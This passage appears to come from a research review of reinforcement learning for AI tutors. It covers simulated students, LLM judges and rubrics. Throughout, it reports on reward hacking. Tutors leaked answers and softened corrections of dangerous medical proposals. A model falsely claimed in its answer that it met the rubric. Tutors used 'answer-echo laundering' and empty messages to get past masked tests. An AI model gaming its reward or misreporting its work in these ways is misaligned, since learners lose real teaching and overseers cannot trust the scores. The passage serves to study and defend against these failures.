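The models' estimates of how long problems would take were wrong. Students in the earlier data had typically reached the quick problems after completing many others, and that practice may be why they finished them quickly. The new policy put these problems first, so students were less prepared and took much longer on them. Every model in the matrix drew its times from the same records, so all of them had the same error, and comparing their results could not reveal it.

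The policy was also especially vulnerable to this mistake because it sorted problems by the quantity the models had wrong. The researchers had designed it by hand, without reinforcement learning, but looking for a policy with good predicted results was enough for the error to matter.

The students also differed from those in the earlier data. When the researchers reran their analysis afterwards, the predicted advantage was much smaller for students from one school district. The models they had fitted to subgroups of students before the trial had still favoured the new policy.

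Neither experiment shows reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, because there is no clear evidence that students did worse than under the baseline. Both experiments do show that a simulation can predict a benefit that does not appear. But a policy derived from a single model of the student can still succeed, as Atkinson's vocabulary policy did. His model of memory allowed for forgetting and could treat each word as separate from the others, so it had fewer relationships to get wrong than a model of 155 connected fractions activities.

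### Language models that play students

Standard knowledge-tracing models cannot process an explanation, so developers of conversational tutors often use language models as simulated students. The students in TutorRL and EDUARDO did not change during training, so each tutor could keep exploiting any quirks its student had.

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested how closely such students resemble real ones, using about 2,000 online chats in which human tutors helped middle school students with mathematics problems. At each point in the test chats, a model wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with the real student's message. The table shows two of their seven measures. The first is how often both messages did the same kind of thing, such as answering a question or asking for information. The second is how often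 the model made the same mistake as the real student when the real student made one.

| Simulated student | Same kind of message (%) | Same mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with simple instructions | 50 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, given the scoring criteria | 58 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on real chats | 67 | 6.6 |
| The same, with further training on the measures | 68 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the real chat | 51 | 18.7 |

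The simple instructions came from TutorRL with minimal changes, although TutorRL gave them to a smaller model. With these instructions, GPT-4.1 made the real student's mistake in about 1 of 45 opportunities. Even with a summary of how the student had behaved in the chat, it made the mistake in only about 1 of 5.

The models that relied on instructions alone also gave too many right answers and asked for information too often. They rarely just acknowledged the tutor or wandered off topic. Real students wrote about four words per message, while GPT-4.1 wrote about eleven even after seeing an example of a real chat. Training on real chats corrected much of this, but the trained models wrote messages that were too short and varied little between students.

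Some of the mismatch is unavoidable because students' mistakes are partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how high a perfect simulator would score. But a tutor whose simulated students seldom make realistic mistakes gets little practice at diagnosing them. It can also earn rewards for vague hints, because a simulated student that can already solve the problem needs little help. Scarlatos and colleagues warn that tutors trained on unrepresentative students could make teaching worse, and recommend trials with real students before wide release. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the field, lists the similar risk that a policy adapts to learning rates that real students don't have.

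Testing a tutor on other simulators can reveal some of these problems. Chang and colleagues tested PEARL on three simulators, and it gained 11.0 to 14.9 points under all three. But simulators can share an error, as in the fractions experiment.

A tutor can also be trained without a person or model playing the student. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For each candidate reply from the tutor, a knowledge-tracing model predicted whether the student's next answer would be right. The researchers combined this prediction with a rating of the reply's teaching quality into a score, and trained the tutor to favor higher-scoring replies.

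This removes the need for realistic student messages, but whether the student gets the next answer right is still a measure of performance during practice. A tutor can make a right answer more likely by explaining the idea well or by doing the hard part itself and then asking "2+3=?". Even a perfectly accurate prediction would reward both, so the rating of teaching quality has to tell them apart. The prediction may also be less accurate for tutor replies that differ from those in the model's training data, and training can push a tutor towards such replies.

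### StudentSim

In StudentSim, Yang and colleagues tried to build better simulated students from the records of real ones. They simulated 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. For each subject, they trained a small language model on records from many students, then adjusted a copy of it to each individual's records.

They judged the simulators on two measures. Fidelity is how well a simulator reproduces what the student did without help. For a chess player $i$, it is the share of a set $S_i$ of unseen positions in which the simulator's move $\hat m$ matches the move $m$ that the player made:

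$$F_i=\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{S_i}\mathbf{1}[\hat m=m]$$

Responsiveness measures the effect of guidance. The simulator sees a position, the player's mistake and a tutor's comment on it, and then moves again. The score is the share of these cases, $T_i$, in which its new move $\hat m^*$ is the best one, $m^*$, according to the chess engine Stockfish:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{T_i}\mathbf{1}[\hat m^*=m^*]$$

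| Simulated chess player | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed to play the student | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

StudentSim's lead over GPT-5.4 on fidelity is partly due to extra information. Its input included the five moves ranked as most likely by Maia2, a model that predicts human moves from the position and the player's rating and cannot read comments. Yang and colleagues left these moves out of GPT-5.4's input so that Maia2's predictions would not influence GPT-5.4's score. Maia2 itself is the fairer comparison, and StudentSim leads it by 6 points. That is still a real improvement, because StudentSim can distinguish between players with the same rating, while Maia2 predicts the same move for all of them.

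A bigger limitation of the responsiveness score is that nobody observed how the real players would have responded to a tutor. The chess records came from ordinary online games without one. Yang and colleagues had language models write the comments and used Stockfish's best move as the student's reply, so the student gets the move right in every training example with a comment. In one comparison, responsiveness was 0.17 without these examples and 0.83 when they made up just 2.5% of the training data.

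Responsiveness also depended on how much the tutor revealed. StudentSim found the best move 99.6% of the time when the comment stated it and 76.5% when the tutor only asked questions, so it was not just copying. Its training contained no examples of players misunderstanding a question, so when it failed, the most likely reason is that the small model could not work out the best move.

### A chess tutor trained on StudentSim

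Yang and colleagues then used StudentSim to train a chess tutor. The tutor sees a real player's mistake and writes an explanation, the simulated player moves again, and Stockfish measures the improvement $\Delta$ in hundredths of a pawn. The reward is

$$r=\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{500}\right)\times g_{\text{style}}\times g_{\text{board}}$$

with $\Delta$ limited to between −1,500 and 1,500. The multiplier $g_{\text{style}}$ is 1 for an explanation that is certainly Socratic, meaning that it teaches by asking questions, and falls to 0.135 for one that certainly isn't. The multiplier $g_{\text{board}}$ falls when an explanation seems to misdescribe the position, for instance by mentioning a piece that isn't there.

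The style multiplier matters because of answer leakage. If a best move is worth 1 and any other move 0, the success rates above suggest that, without the multiplier, stating the move earns 0.996 and asking questions earns 0.765. The tutor should then learn to give away the answer. With the multiplier, stating the move earns about $0.996\times0.135$, or 0.13, and asking questions still earns 0.765. The multiplier, more than the simulated student, therefore probably made questioning the better strategy.

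Eight competitive chess players rated explanations from three tutors without knowing which tutor had written each one. One tutor had no reinforcement learning, one had trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and one had trained with StudentSim.

| Tutor | Free of serious errors (%) | Guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7 | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6 | 3.08 | 2.42 |
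| StudentSim as the student | 90.5 | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained on StudentSim came first on all three measures, but its reward used a different simulated student from the GPT-5.4 version and also included the two multipliers, which the GPT-5.4 version lacked. One multiplier directly rewarded accurate descriptions of the board. The other rewarded Socratic explanations, and the raters judged personalisation for a student who prefers Socratic teaching. The two largest gains, in accuracy and personalisation, were therefore in qualities that the multipliers rewarded.

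Yang and colleagues argue that the multipliers are part of StudentSim's advantage because they use the simulator's internal state, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. That is a fair reason to prefer StudentSim as a tool, but it doesn't show that a more realistic student led to better teaching. Testing that would require a tutor trained on StudentSim without the multipliers. Guidance, which neither multiplier targeted directly, improved less, by 0.32 points over the tutor without reinforcement learning and by 0.14 among the three highest-rated players.

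The study also evaluated the tutors' explanations without measuring learning. No student used any of the three tutors, and Yang and colleagues leave that test to a later study. Experienced players can judge whether an explanation is correct and clear, but they may not be able to judge how much a student would learn from it. In the Turkish school trial, even the students misjudged how much they had learned from an AI tutor.

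### Students who are too easy to teach

StudentSim's measure gives the highest score to a simulated student that finds the right answer after every piece of guidance. Real students often misread hints, ignore them or give up, and a simulator that reproduced this would score lower. Among the stuck chemistry students that Ahtisham and colleagues studied, at most about 40% recovered on the next turn, even when the tutor addressed their error. Planning a chemistry solution is a different task from choosing a chess move, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't support 91% as a realistic target.

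A simulated student that succeeds too easily also makes it harder to tell good teaching from bad. In this experiment, training compared four explanations of the same mistake at a time. If the simulated player finds the best move 91% of the time whatever the tutor writes, all four explanations lead to that move in about two thirds of cases. They then earn the same reward for the improved move, and their total rewards can differ only through the multipliers. A policy may also learn to rely on hints that are too brief or too demanding for real players, because they work on the simulated one.

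Yang and colleagues defend their measure with reasonable arguments for some responsiveness, but these don't show that more is always better. A simulated student who never responds to guidance is useless for training, because every explanation would get the same reward. They also want simulators to cover the whole range of help, including direct correction for students who benefit from it. Recording how real students respond to each kind of guidance would be expensive.

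A better target would be to match how often real students correct themselves after each kind of guidance. If 40% of players find the move after a Socratic question, a simulator that finds it 40% of the time is better than one that finds it 76%, provided it also fails on the same positions. Yang and colleagues say that future datasets could replace the engine's move with the student's actual next response. They also found that adjusting the mix of training examples changes how well a simulator responds to Socratic questions, so developers could make the simulator less responsive once they knew how responsive real students are.

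Even if StudentSim matched a player's next move, it would not capture what happens afterwards. It simulates one revision after one piece of guidance, and the simulated player carries nothing over to the next position. An explanation that helps only with the current move therefore earns as much reward as one that would improve the player's games for months.

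## What happens when an automated judge scores the teaching?

A chess engine can identify the best move, and a program can check whether a student solved an equation, but neither can determine whether a tutor should have asked another question or explained the idea. Several replies may suit the same student, and the best one depends on what that student already knows. Experienced teachers can rate a conversation, but training needs a rating for every conversation the tutor produces. Developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the tutor against a rubric (a list of written criteria). TutorRL used its judges only to decide whether to apply a penalty, while other developers use a judge's scores as the whole reward.

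### Good ratings and actual learning

Automated judges can come fairly close to expert opinion. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for mathematics tutoring, the scores from a judge with a rubric correlated at 0.725 with those of human experts, which leaves about half the variation in the experts' scores unexplained. Two different judge models agreed almost perfectly, at over 0.98, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

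*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias towards features like length, flattery or claims that the response is good, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Reward hacking occurs when training raises $B$ instead of $r_{\text{true}}$.

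Even an unbiased judge can miss whether a student learned, because the "real quality" it estimates is usually an expert's opinion of the conversation. The guarded tutor in the Turkish school trial behaved much as a tutoring rubric prescribes, yet it left exam scores almost unchanged. Of the 88 studies of language-model tutoring that *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* examined, 77 evaluated teaching quality, but only 34 reported any later result for the student or the task.

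Optimising for a rubric can lower experts' ratings even when the scoring is perfectly consistent. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) asked a tutor to plan five activities for a described student and make five choices about each, such as how much support to give. A fixed table scored each choice from −1 to 1 by how well it suited the student, and the plan's score was the average. They then fine-tuned an open model to correct the lowest-scoring plans. The average score for those cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans had been corrected, fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

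If a choice $a$ scores $s(a)$ for this student, the average over five activities is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5}s(a_t)$$

The score is highest when all five activities use the same best-scoring choice, and the trained model repeated that choice in every case. A student who needs close guidance in the first activity should need less by the fifth, but the table scored all five as if the student never changed. A judge that rated each of a tutor's messages separately would create the same incentive to repeat, though one that read the whole conversation could at least penalise the repetition.

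### A friendly tutor and a dangerous mistake

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a tutor to lead groups of medical students through a patient's case by asking questions. Language models played the students and the patient. In early experiments with general rewards for educational quality, the tutor learned two shortcuts.

When the reward stressed whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor revealed it early, so the students got the right answer without examining the evidence or discussing their doubts. When the reward stressed friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable and sometimes softened or skipped a correction after a student proposed something dangerous. The student could then leave the conversation still believing it. He and colleagues give no figures for how often either happened.

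Their final rubric has three groups of criteria, which cover:

- the format of the reply, and whether it asks the group an open question;
- the tutor's private analysis of each student and of the group;
- the accuracy and safety of the medical content.

The judge scores each group of criteria under separate instructions, and the reward is normally the sum of the scores. If the reply gets a negative score for factual accuracy, safety or basic structure, a veto replaces the sum with −15.

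Suppose one reply scores 6 points for its questions and analysis and −1 for safety, while a duller but safe reply scores 4 in total. A plain sum would rank the unsafe reply higher, by 5 to 4. With the veto, the unsafe reply scores −15, and points for style cannot make up the difference.

When violations are common, the veto can weaken the distinction between good and mediocre teaching. Suppose eight replies earn 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. GRPO, which He and colleagues also used, gives the 5s a training score of +1.41 and the 3s −1.41. If a veto turns one of the 4s into −15, those scores become +0.53 and +0.22. The algorithm now encourages mediocre teaching as well as good teaching, with a much smaller gap between them, because both are so much better than the vetoed reply. In ClinTutor-R1's training, vetoes fell from 8–12% of replies early on to below 2%, so this would have mattered less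 as training continued.

To see what each part of the reward contributed, He and colleagues trained versions that each left out one part. A GPT-4.1 judge scored each version from 1 to 10 on unseen cases.

| Reward | Teaching strategy | Group management | Professionalism and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8.33 | 8.41 | 8.26 |
| Without the veto | 8.30 | 8.39 | 6.92 |
| Without the clinical criteria | 8.28 | 8.38 | 7.55 |

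Without the veto, the tutor's teaching looked just as good but was much less safe, so a judge that scored only teaching style would have missed the problem. Oddly, removing all the clinical criteria did less harm than removing only the veto, possibly because the version without those criteria kept the veto.

He and colleagues also planted errors in simulated students, including unsafe proposals. In 88.5% of trials, the student acknowledged and corrected the error on the next turn. This tests whether the tutor corrects students instead of agreeing with them as the early tutor did, although simulated students may accept correction more readily than real ones. Two hundred medical students who tried the tutor rated it 8.61 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.42 for OpenAI's o3. He and colleagues say that measuring lasting learning will require longer trials.

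### PEARL's eight criteria

The judge for PEARL, a mathematics tutor from Chang and colleagues, uses a broader rubric. It reads the whole conversation and scores accuracy, leakage control, completeness, cognitive load (whether the tutor keeps information manageable), Socratic guidance, metacognition (whether the student reflects on their own reasoning), adaptation to the student, and emotional support.

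A reward gate sets all eight scores to zero if the tutor did not complete the teaching, so a tutor can't earn points for a pleasant conversation that stops halfway. The program then compares the conversations in a group on each criterion separately and averages the eight results, which keeps the criterion with the widest spread of scores from dominating the training.

The judge also receives the simulated student's state, including which pieces of knowledge the student has mastered. It can therefore treat the same explanation as a leak if the student has not yet tried the problem, and as reasonable help if the student has been stuck for some time. This partly answers the objection to a flat penalty for leakage, but the judge's information is only as realistic as the simulator that supplies it.

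Unlike ClinTutor-R1, PEARL has no veto for factual errors. Accuracy counts for one eighth of the total score, so higher scores elsewhere can offset a mistake.

Training against the judge raised the average score it gave from 81.5 to 88.6 and lengthened conversations from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. Some of the extra rounds may have been useful, but most were unnecessary for a high score. After Chang and colleagues refined how they combined the scores and added a length penalty, the average was 92.9, with conversations of 6.9 rounds. But the penalty lowered the scores for guidance and adaptation.

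PEARL's ranking depended on which judge scored it. The table compares the judge that supplied the training reward with a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Judge | Untrained model | PEARL | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 79.6 | 92.9 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 84.2 | 85.7 |

The judge used to train PEARL scored it above GPT-5.1, but Gemini, a second automated judge, scored GPT-5.1 higher. Teachers who compared conversations without knowing which tutor produced them also favoured GPT-5.1, choosing it in 52% of cases and PEARL in 38%. Most of PEARL's improvement over the untrained model still seems real, because Gemini's scores rose by even more than the training judge's, and teachers chose PEARL over the untrained model about twice as often as the reverse. Gemini is not a fully independent check, since its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, labelled the training judge's examples.

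The same caution applies to PEARL's gains with other simulated students. The scores with PEARL's own simulator are identical to the training judge's scores in the table, so this test apparently changed the student but kept the judge. The results are good evidence that PEARL doesn't depend on one simulator's quirks, but they don't show whether it exploits the judge's quirks.

The training judge agreed with teachers on 82% of 300 pairs of conversations. Agreement was 94% when one conversation was clearly better and 69% when the two were close. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts by the same tutor at the same problem, and those attempts are likely to become more alike during training. The judge may therefore be least reliable on the comparisons that matter most late in training.

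### How researchers measure judge exploitation

The most detailed measurements come from outside tutoring, in models trained to answer medical and scientific questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used one judge for training and a reference panel of three stronger models for checking. At regular intervals they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected:

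$$E_t=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$, and $J_t$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three reference judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. A common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. A judge could make the same error with a tutoring criterion such as "finds the student's mistake and asks a question that helps the student correct it" by crediting any question that follows a mistake.

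A better judge solved only part of the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference models compare answers using the rubric, they favoured the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they favoured the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little of it penalised errors or padding. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate.

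PEARL's metacognition score could have a similar weakness. Gemini's score for it rose from 37.0 to 82.6, the largest gain on any criterion. The criterion rewards a tutor for asking students to explain or check their work and for summarising the method at the end. A tutor can do both in every conversation, even when neither makes the student think.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found a cruder exploit. They trained a model to imitate answers written by a larger model that had seen the rubric, then used reinforcement learning to raise its rubric score on science questions. The model began to include claims in many of its answers that they met the requirements. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it described the steps, claimed to have written at least 7,000 words, and stated that the response met the rubric. The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave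 0.648 to an answer to the same question that contained actual formulas.

A search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's answers. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade only the flagged answers, telling it not to credit bare claims. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged answers must have lost about 0.57 points each on average. With a different method of preparing the model for reinforcement learning, the search flagged 1.7% of answers, and regrading lowered the score from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge could recognise empty claims when told not to credit them, so a larger judge was not the only remedy.

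Something similar has already happened in tutoring. In the calculator problem, the TutorRL tutor assured the student that it was not giving the answer away. One conversation doesn't show that the tutor learned to say this in training, but developers could search their transcripts for such phrases and regrade those transcripts in the same way.

The percentages depend on the judge, the rubric and the task, so they don't carry over to tutoring. The same mechanism should still apply, because a tutor trained on a rubric is also rewarded for anything the judge wrongly accepts. A tutor may also be able to raise its score by influencing the student's replies, which are part of the transcript. For example, it could learn to prompt students to say that they understand.

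Reference judges are also less useful in tutoring. A stronger model can check whether a scientific answer contains a derivation by reading the answer, but it can't directly observe what a student has learned by reading a tutoring transcript.

### Defences against exploitation

Developers can look for a judge's weaknesses before training. In experiments on checking mathematics answers, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) predicted which flaw a model would exploit first. They multiplied how often the untrained model produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. Language models already tend to give answers away, so by this reasoning a tutoring judge that is lenient about it is at high risk of being exploited.

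Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges each wrongly accept a bad reply 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will accept it only 0.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak training judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but that both judges made the various kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. Adding more language models as judges may therefore help less than the calculation for independent errors suggests.

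Evaluating a tutor with a second judge can expose exploitation of the first, as it did when PEARL lost its lead over GPT-5.1. It doesn't prevent the exploitation, and the check weakens if developers keep choosing whichever tutor the second judge scores highest.

Another defence makes the rubric less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random share of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. Without dropout, the score from a stronger judge on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Dropping 60% made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none.

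Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5%, well above the late average with dropout, although finding the peak requires the stronger, more expensive judge. Dropout also can't reward anything the rubric leaves out, because it rewards the same criteria on average. In a tutor like ClinTutor-R1, the safety criteria would have to be exempt from dropout, or the veto would miss unsafe replies at some steps.

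All of these defences are meant to make the score a more accurate rating of the conversation. Suppose two students give the same replies to the same questions, one by following the reasoning and the other by picking up cues from the tutor's wording. Their transcripts are identical, so no number of judges or choice of criteria gives a basis for scoring them differently. The difference would show only when each student faced a new problem without the tutor.

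## Does testing the student on an unseen problem remove the incentive?

A tutor should gain little reward from stating the answer if the student must then solve a different problem. Macina and colleagues based EDUARDO, their method for training tutors, on this idea. It uses the same simulated student as TutorRL but tests the student on an unseen problem and hides everything the tutor said. This test removed most of the extra reward for stating the answer, but tutors trained on it still gave away solutions in most conversations unless a separate rule penalized this.

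### A new problem and a hidden tutor

EDUARDO trained four tutors from the Qwen family of open language models, with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters. Each conversation covers one mathematics problem, with at most 10 messages from the student and 11 from the tutor. The tutor has to work out the solution itself. The student is not told to act confused, so its mistakes are the model's own.

To create a test variant of each problem, Macina and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 10,500 problems from a public collection with new numbers or a new story, keeping the method of solution. The same model then solved each variant without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept the variant only if the two answers agreed. The student attempted each version 16 times. The researchers rejected variants that it solved more than 75% of the time, or whose solve rate differed from the original's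 by more than 37.5 percentage points. Nearly 99% of the problems ended up with a usable variant. The researchers then dropped pairs in which the student never solved one version, or solved it more than 90% of the time, leaving 8,671 pairs. The student's average solve rate was about 29% on the originals and 28% on the variants.

The variants are very close to the originals. In one pair, the student has to sum the prime factors of 85,085 and then of 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, so remembering the first answer doesn't help with the second. But the numbers are 5 × 17,017 and 2 × 17,017, so they share four of their five prime factors, and a student with the first factorisation in its notes already has most of the second.

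After the conversation, the program masks the tutor's messages by replacing each one with "(hidden)", then shows the student the new problem. The student can still read its own messages and makes 16 attempts. The mask is meant to make the reward depend on what the student wrote.

### Two gates and a learning gain

A conversation must also pass two reward gates before it can receive any reward for learning. A judge model reads the conversation and votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides.

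The handover gate enforces EDUARDO's strict leakage rule, which covers key methods and worked-out steps as well as final answers. The correctness gate rejects tutors that make false statements, confirm wrong steps, leave student errors unaddressed, never engage with the problem, or ask the student to repeat something they supplied.

Under the handover gate, a tutor may name a method once the student has made an attempt. It may also demonstrate the method on a different example. This rule is better than a flat ban on explaining, because research that Ahtisham and colleagues review found that explanations work best after a student gets stuck.

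The learning gain is the normalized gain in the student's solve rate on the variant, from $p_{\text{pre}}$ before the conversation to $p_{\text{post}}$ afterwards:

$$\Delta=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}}}{1-p_{\text{pre}}} & \text{if } p_{\text{post}}>p_{\text{pre}}\\[2ex] p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A student who goes from 0.25 to 0.55 has risen by 0.30 out of a possible 0.75, for a gain of 0.40. The reward is then

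$$R=\begin{cases}\Delta\,\gamma & \text{if both gates pass and }\Delta>0\\ \Delta & \text{if both gates pass and }\Delta\le 0\\ -0.2 & \text{if either gate fails}\end{cases}$$

The factor $\gamma$ lowers the reward for tutors that write too much. It is 1 as long as each message stays within 150 tokens (word pieces) and the private reasoning behind it stays within 512. If every message were 300 tokens long, $\gamma$ would be 0.5, and the gain of 0.40 would give a reward of 0.20.

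A failed gate replaces the gain with −0.2, so even a perfect test score can't make up for giving the student the solution, whereas it could under TutorRL's adjustable penalty.

### Twice the telling for the same gain

Macina and colleagues tested what each part contributes by training versions of the 4-billion-parameter tutor that each lacked one part, then running them on 494 new problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no role in the reward, judged how often these versions gave away the solution. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model preferred the tutor's next message to the human teacher's in recorded conversations.

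| Version | Gain on new problem | Solution handed over (%) | Preferred to the teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EDUARDO | 0.25 | 31 | 78 |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61 | 65 |
| Without the mask | 0.24 | 13 | 65 |
| Tested on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47 | 56 |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away solutions about twice as often, but the gain on the transfer test barely changed. The 95% intervals for the two gains, 0.21 to 0.29 and 0.20 to 0.27, mostly overlap. A developer who looked only at that test could not have told the two tutors apart.

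The test can't distinguish a student that worked out a step from one that copied it, because a frozen student can use only the text in front of it, which the mask reduces to its own messages. Suppose the problem is to find $m^2-2m+1$, where $m$ is a root of $x^2-2x-7=0$. One student notices that $m^2-2m$ must equal 7 and writes that the answer is 8. Another reads this in the tutor's message and restates it in the same words. Their notes are now identical, so they have the same chance of solving the variant, which asks for $r^2-5r+10$ when $r^2-5r=4$. A person would probably remember the step better after working it out than after copying it, but a frozen model can use either set of notes equally well.

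Training then does not discourage the tutor from giving away the solution. EDUARDO runs 16 conversations per problem and adjusts the tutor towards those that beat the group's average. Suppose the tutor gives away the solution in eight of them and guides the student in the other eight, and every conversation earns a reward of 0.24. None beats the average, so the tutor does not change. With the gates, the eight conversations that give away the solution earn −0.2 each, and the average drops to 0.02. The guided conversations are then 0.22 above the average and the others 0.22 below it. Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned".

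The data fit this explanation but don't establish it, because nobody knows how often the 4-billion-parameter model handed over solutions before training. Its measured rate was 17%, but 70% of its messages reached the student empty because its private reasoning had used up the available space, and an empty message can't reveal a solution. Training without the gates may have preserved an existing tendency or strengthened it. Handing over solutions could even have raised the reward slightly, since the version without gates averaged 398 tokens of private reasoning per message, within the 512 that $\gamma$ allows, while the full version averaged 544.

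### Why the gates work better with the new test

The transfer test still helps, because it makes the gates' job easier. Let $g$ be the gain from guiding the student, $t$ the gain from telling, and $q$ the share of handovers that the judge catches. If the judge never rejects honest guidance, telling earns on average

$$(1-q)\,t-0.2\,q$$

On a test of the tutored problem with the tutor's words in view, telling might give $t=1$ and guidance $g=0.4$. Guidance then earns more reward only if the judge catches more than half of the handovers. On the masked test of a new problem, both might give 0.24. Because the learning gain no longer favors telling, even an unreliable judge is enough to make guidance earn more. Catching one in ten handovers puts the reward for telling below the reward for guidance, and catching half cuts it to 0.02.

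This would explain why handovers rose from 31% to 47% when the researchers kept the mask and the gates but tested the student on the tutored problem. In that test, a student that has repeated the final answer can find it in its own notes, so telling the student the answer is again worth more than guiding it.

But 31% is still a high handover rate for a tutor trained with both gates. The 9- and 14-billion-parameter tutors handed over solutions in 25% and 32% of conversations, and the 27-billion-parameter tutor did so in 9%, the same as before training. Only the 14-billion-parameter tutor improved greatly, from 98% before training. The shared penalty may be part of the problem, because a conversation that has already failed the correctness gate scores −0.2 whether or not the tutor also hands over the solution. This weakens the deterrent most for tutors that often make mistakes, which tend to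 be the small ones.

### Blocking an answer instead of penalising it

*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to make giving away the answer useless. When the tutor reveals the final answer, a checker blocks the message before the student model sees it, and the student replies with a scripted complaint. A similar check blocks teaching that doesn't suit the student's hidden preference, such as wanting to compare two methods. The tutor's reward is the student's improvement, and blocked messages get no share of it.

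Adding explicit penalties to this system made the tutor worse. Its teaching-quality score on MathTutorBench, a set of tutoring tasks, fell from 79.2% without penalties to 70.6% with a penalty of 0.25 for each failed check and 66.0% with a penalty of 0.5. This looks like the opposite of EDUARDO's result, where removing the penalty was harmful.

The two results are compatible because Sherpa already discourages the tutor from telling the student the solution. A blocked message uses up a turn and gives the student nothing, whereas in EDUARDO the solution reaches the student, who can write it down. Sherpa's penalties may also have made the tutor too cautious, because they punished it for guessing a student's preference wrongly, and it can find out the preference only by trying.

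Sherpa's check looks only for the final answer, so it lets worked steps through. The student then takes its test on the same problem with the accepted messages in view, so a tutor could do all the reasoning and leave only "2+3=?" for the student. EDUARDO's handover gate is meant to prevent this.

### Copying the tutor's words past the mask

The mask hides the tutor's messages but not an answer the student has copied into their own. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors exploit this by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which the researchers call "answer-echo laundering". They also saw tutors send messages with no content and receive the reward for whatever the student worked out alone.

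The correctness gate now rejects tutors that ask for repetition, and the researchers also read conversations and had another judge rate how much of the work the student did. But a student may restate an explanation without being asked, as language models often do. The rule on repetition doesn't cover this, so only the handover gate can prevent it, by catching the original explanation. The student can still use a copied method on the new problem, though not a copied answer, as the factorisation example shows. Copying therefore gets around the mask whenever the judge misses the handover.

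The ablation can't show how much the mask achieves. The version trained without the mask handed over only 13% of solutions, the lowest rate in the table, but 27% of its messages were empty and 40% of its conversations ran out of space. A more direct check, which the paper doesn't report, would be to delete every student sentence that restates an earlier tutor message and then repeat the test. If the gain disappeared, copying would have been its source.

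Results from other tutors contain a hint that training found a way around the mask. Each gain below comes from a masked test.

| Tutor | Solution handed over (%) | Gain on new problem | Gain on tutored problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 93 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| TutorRL | 83 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 98 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| EDUARDO, 14 billion | 32 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 9 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
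| EDUARDO, 27 billion | 9 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

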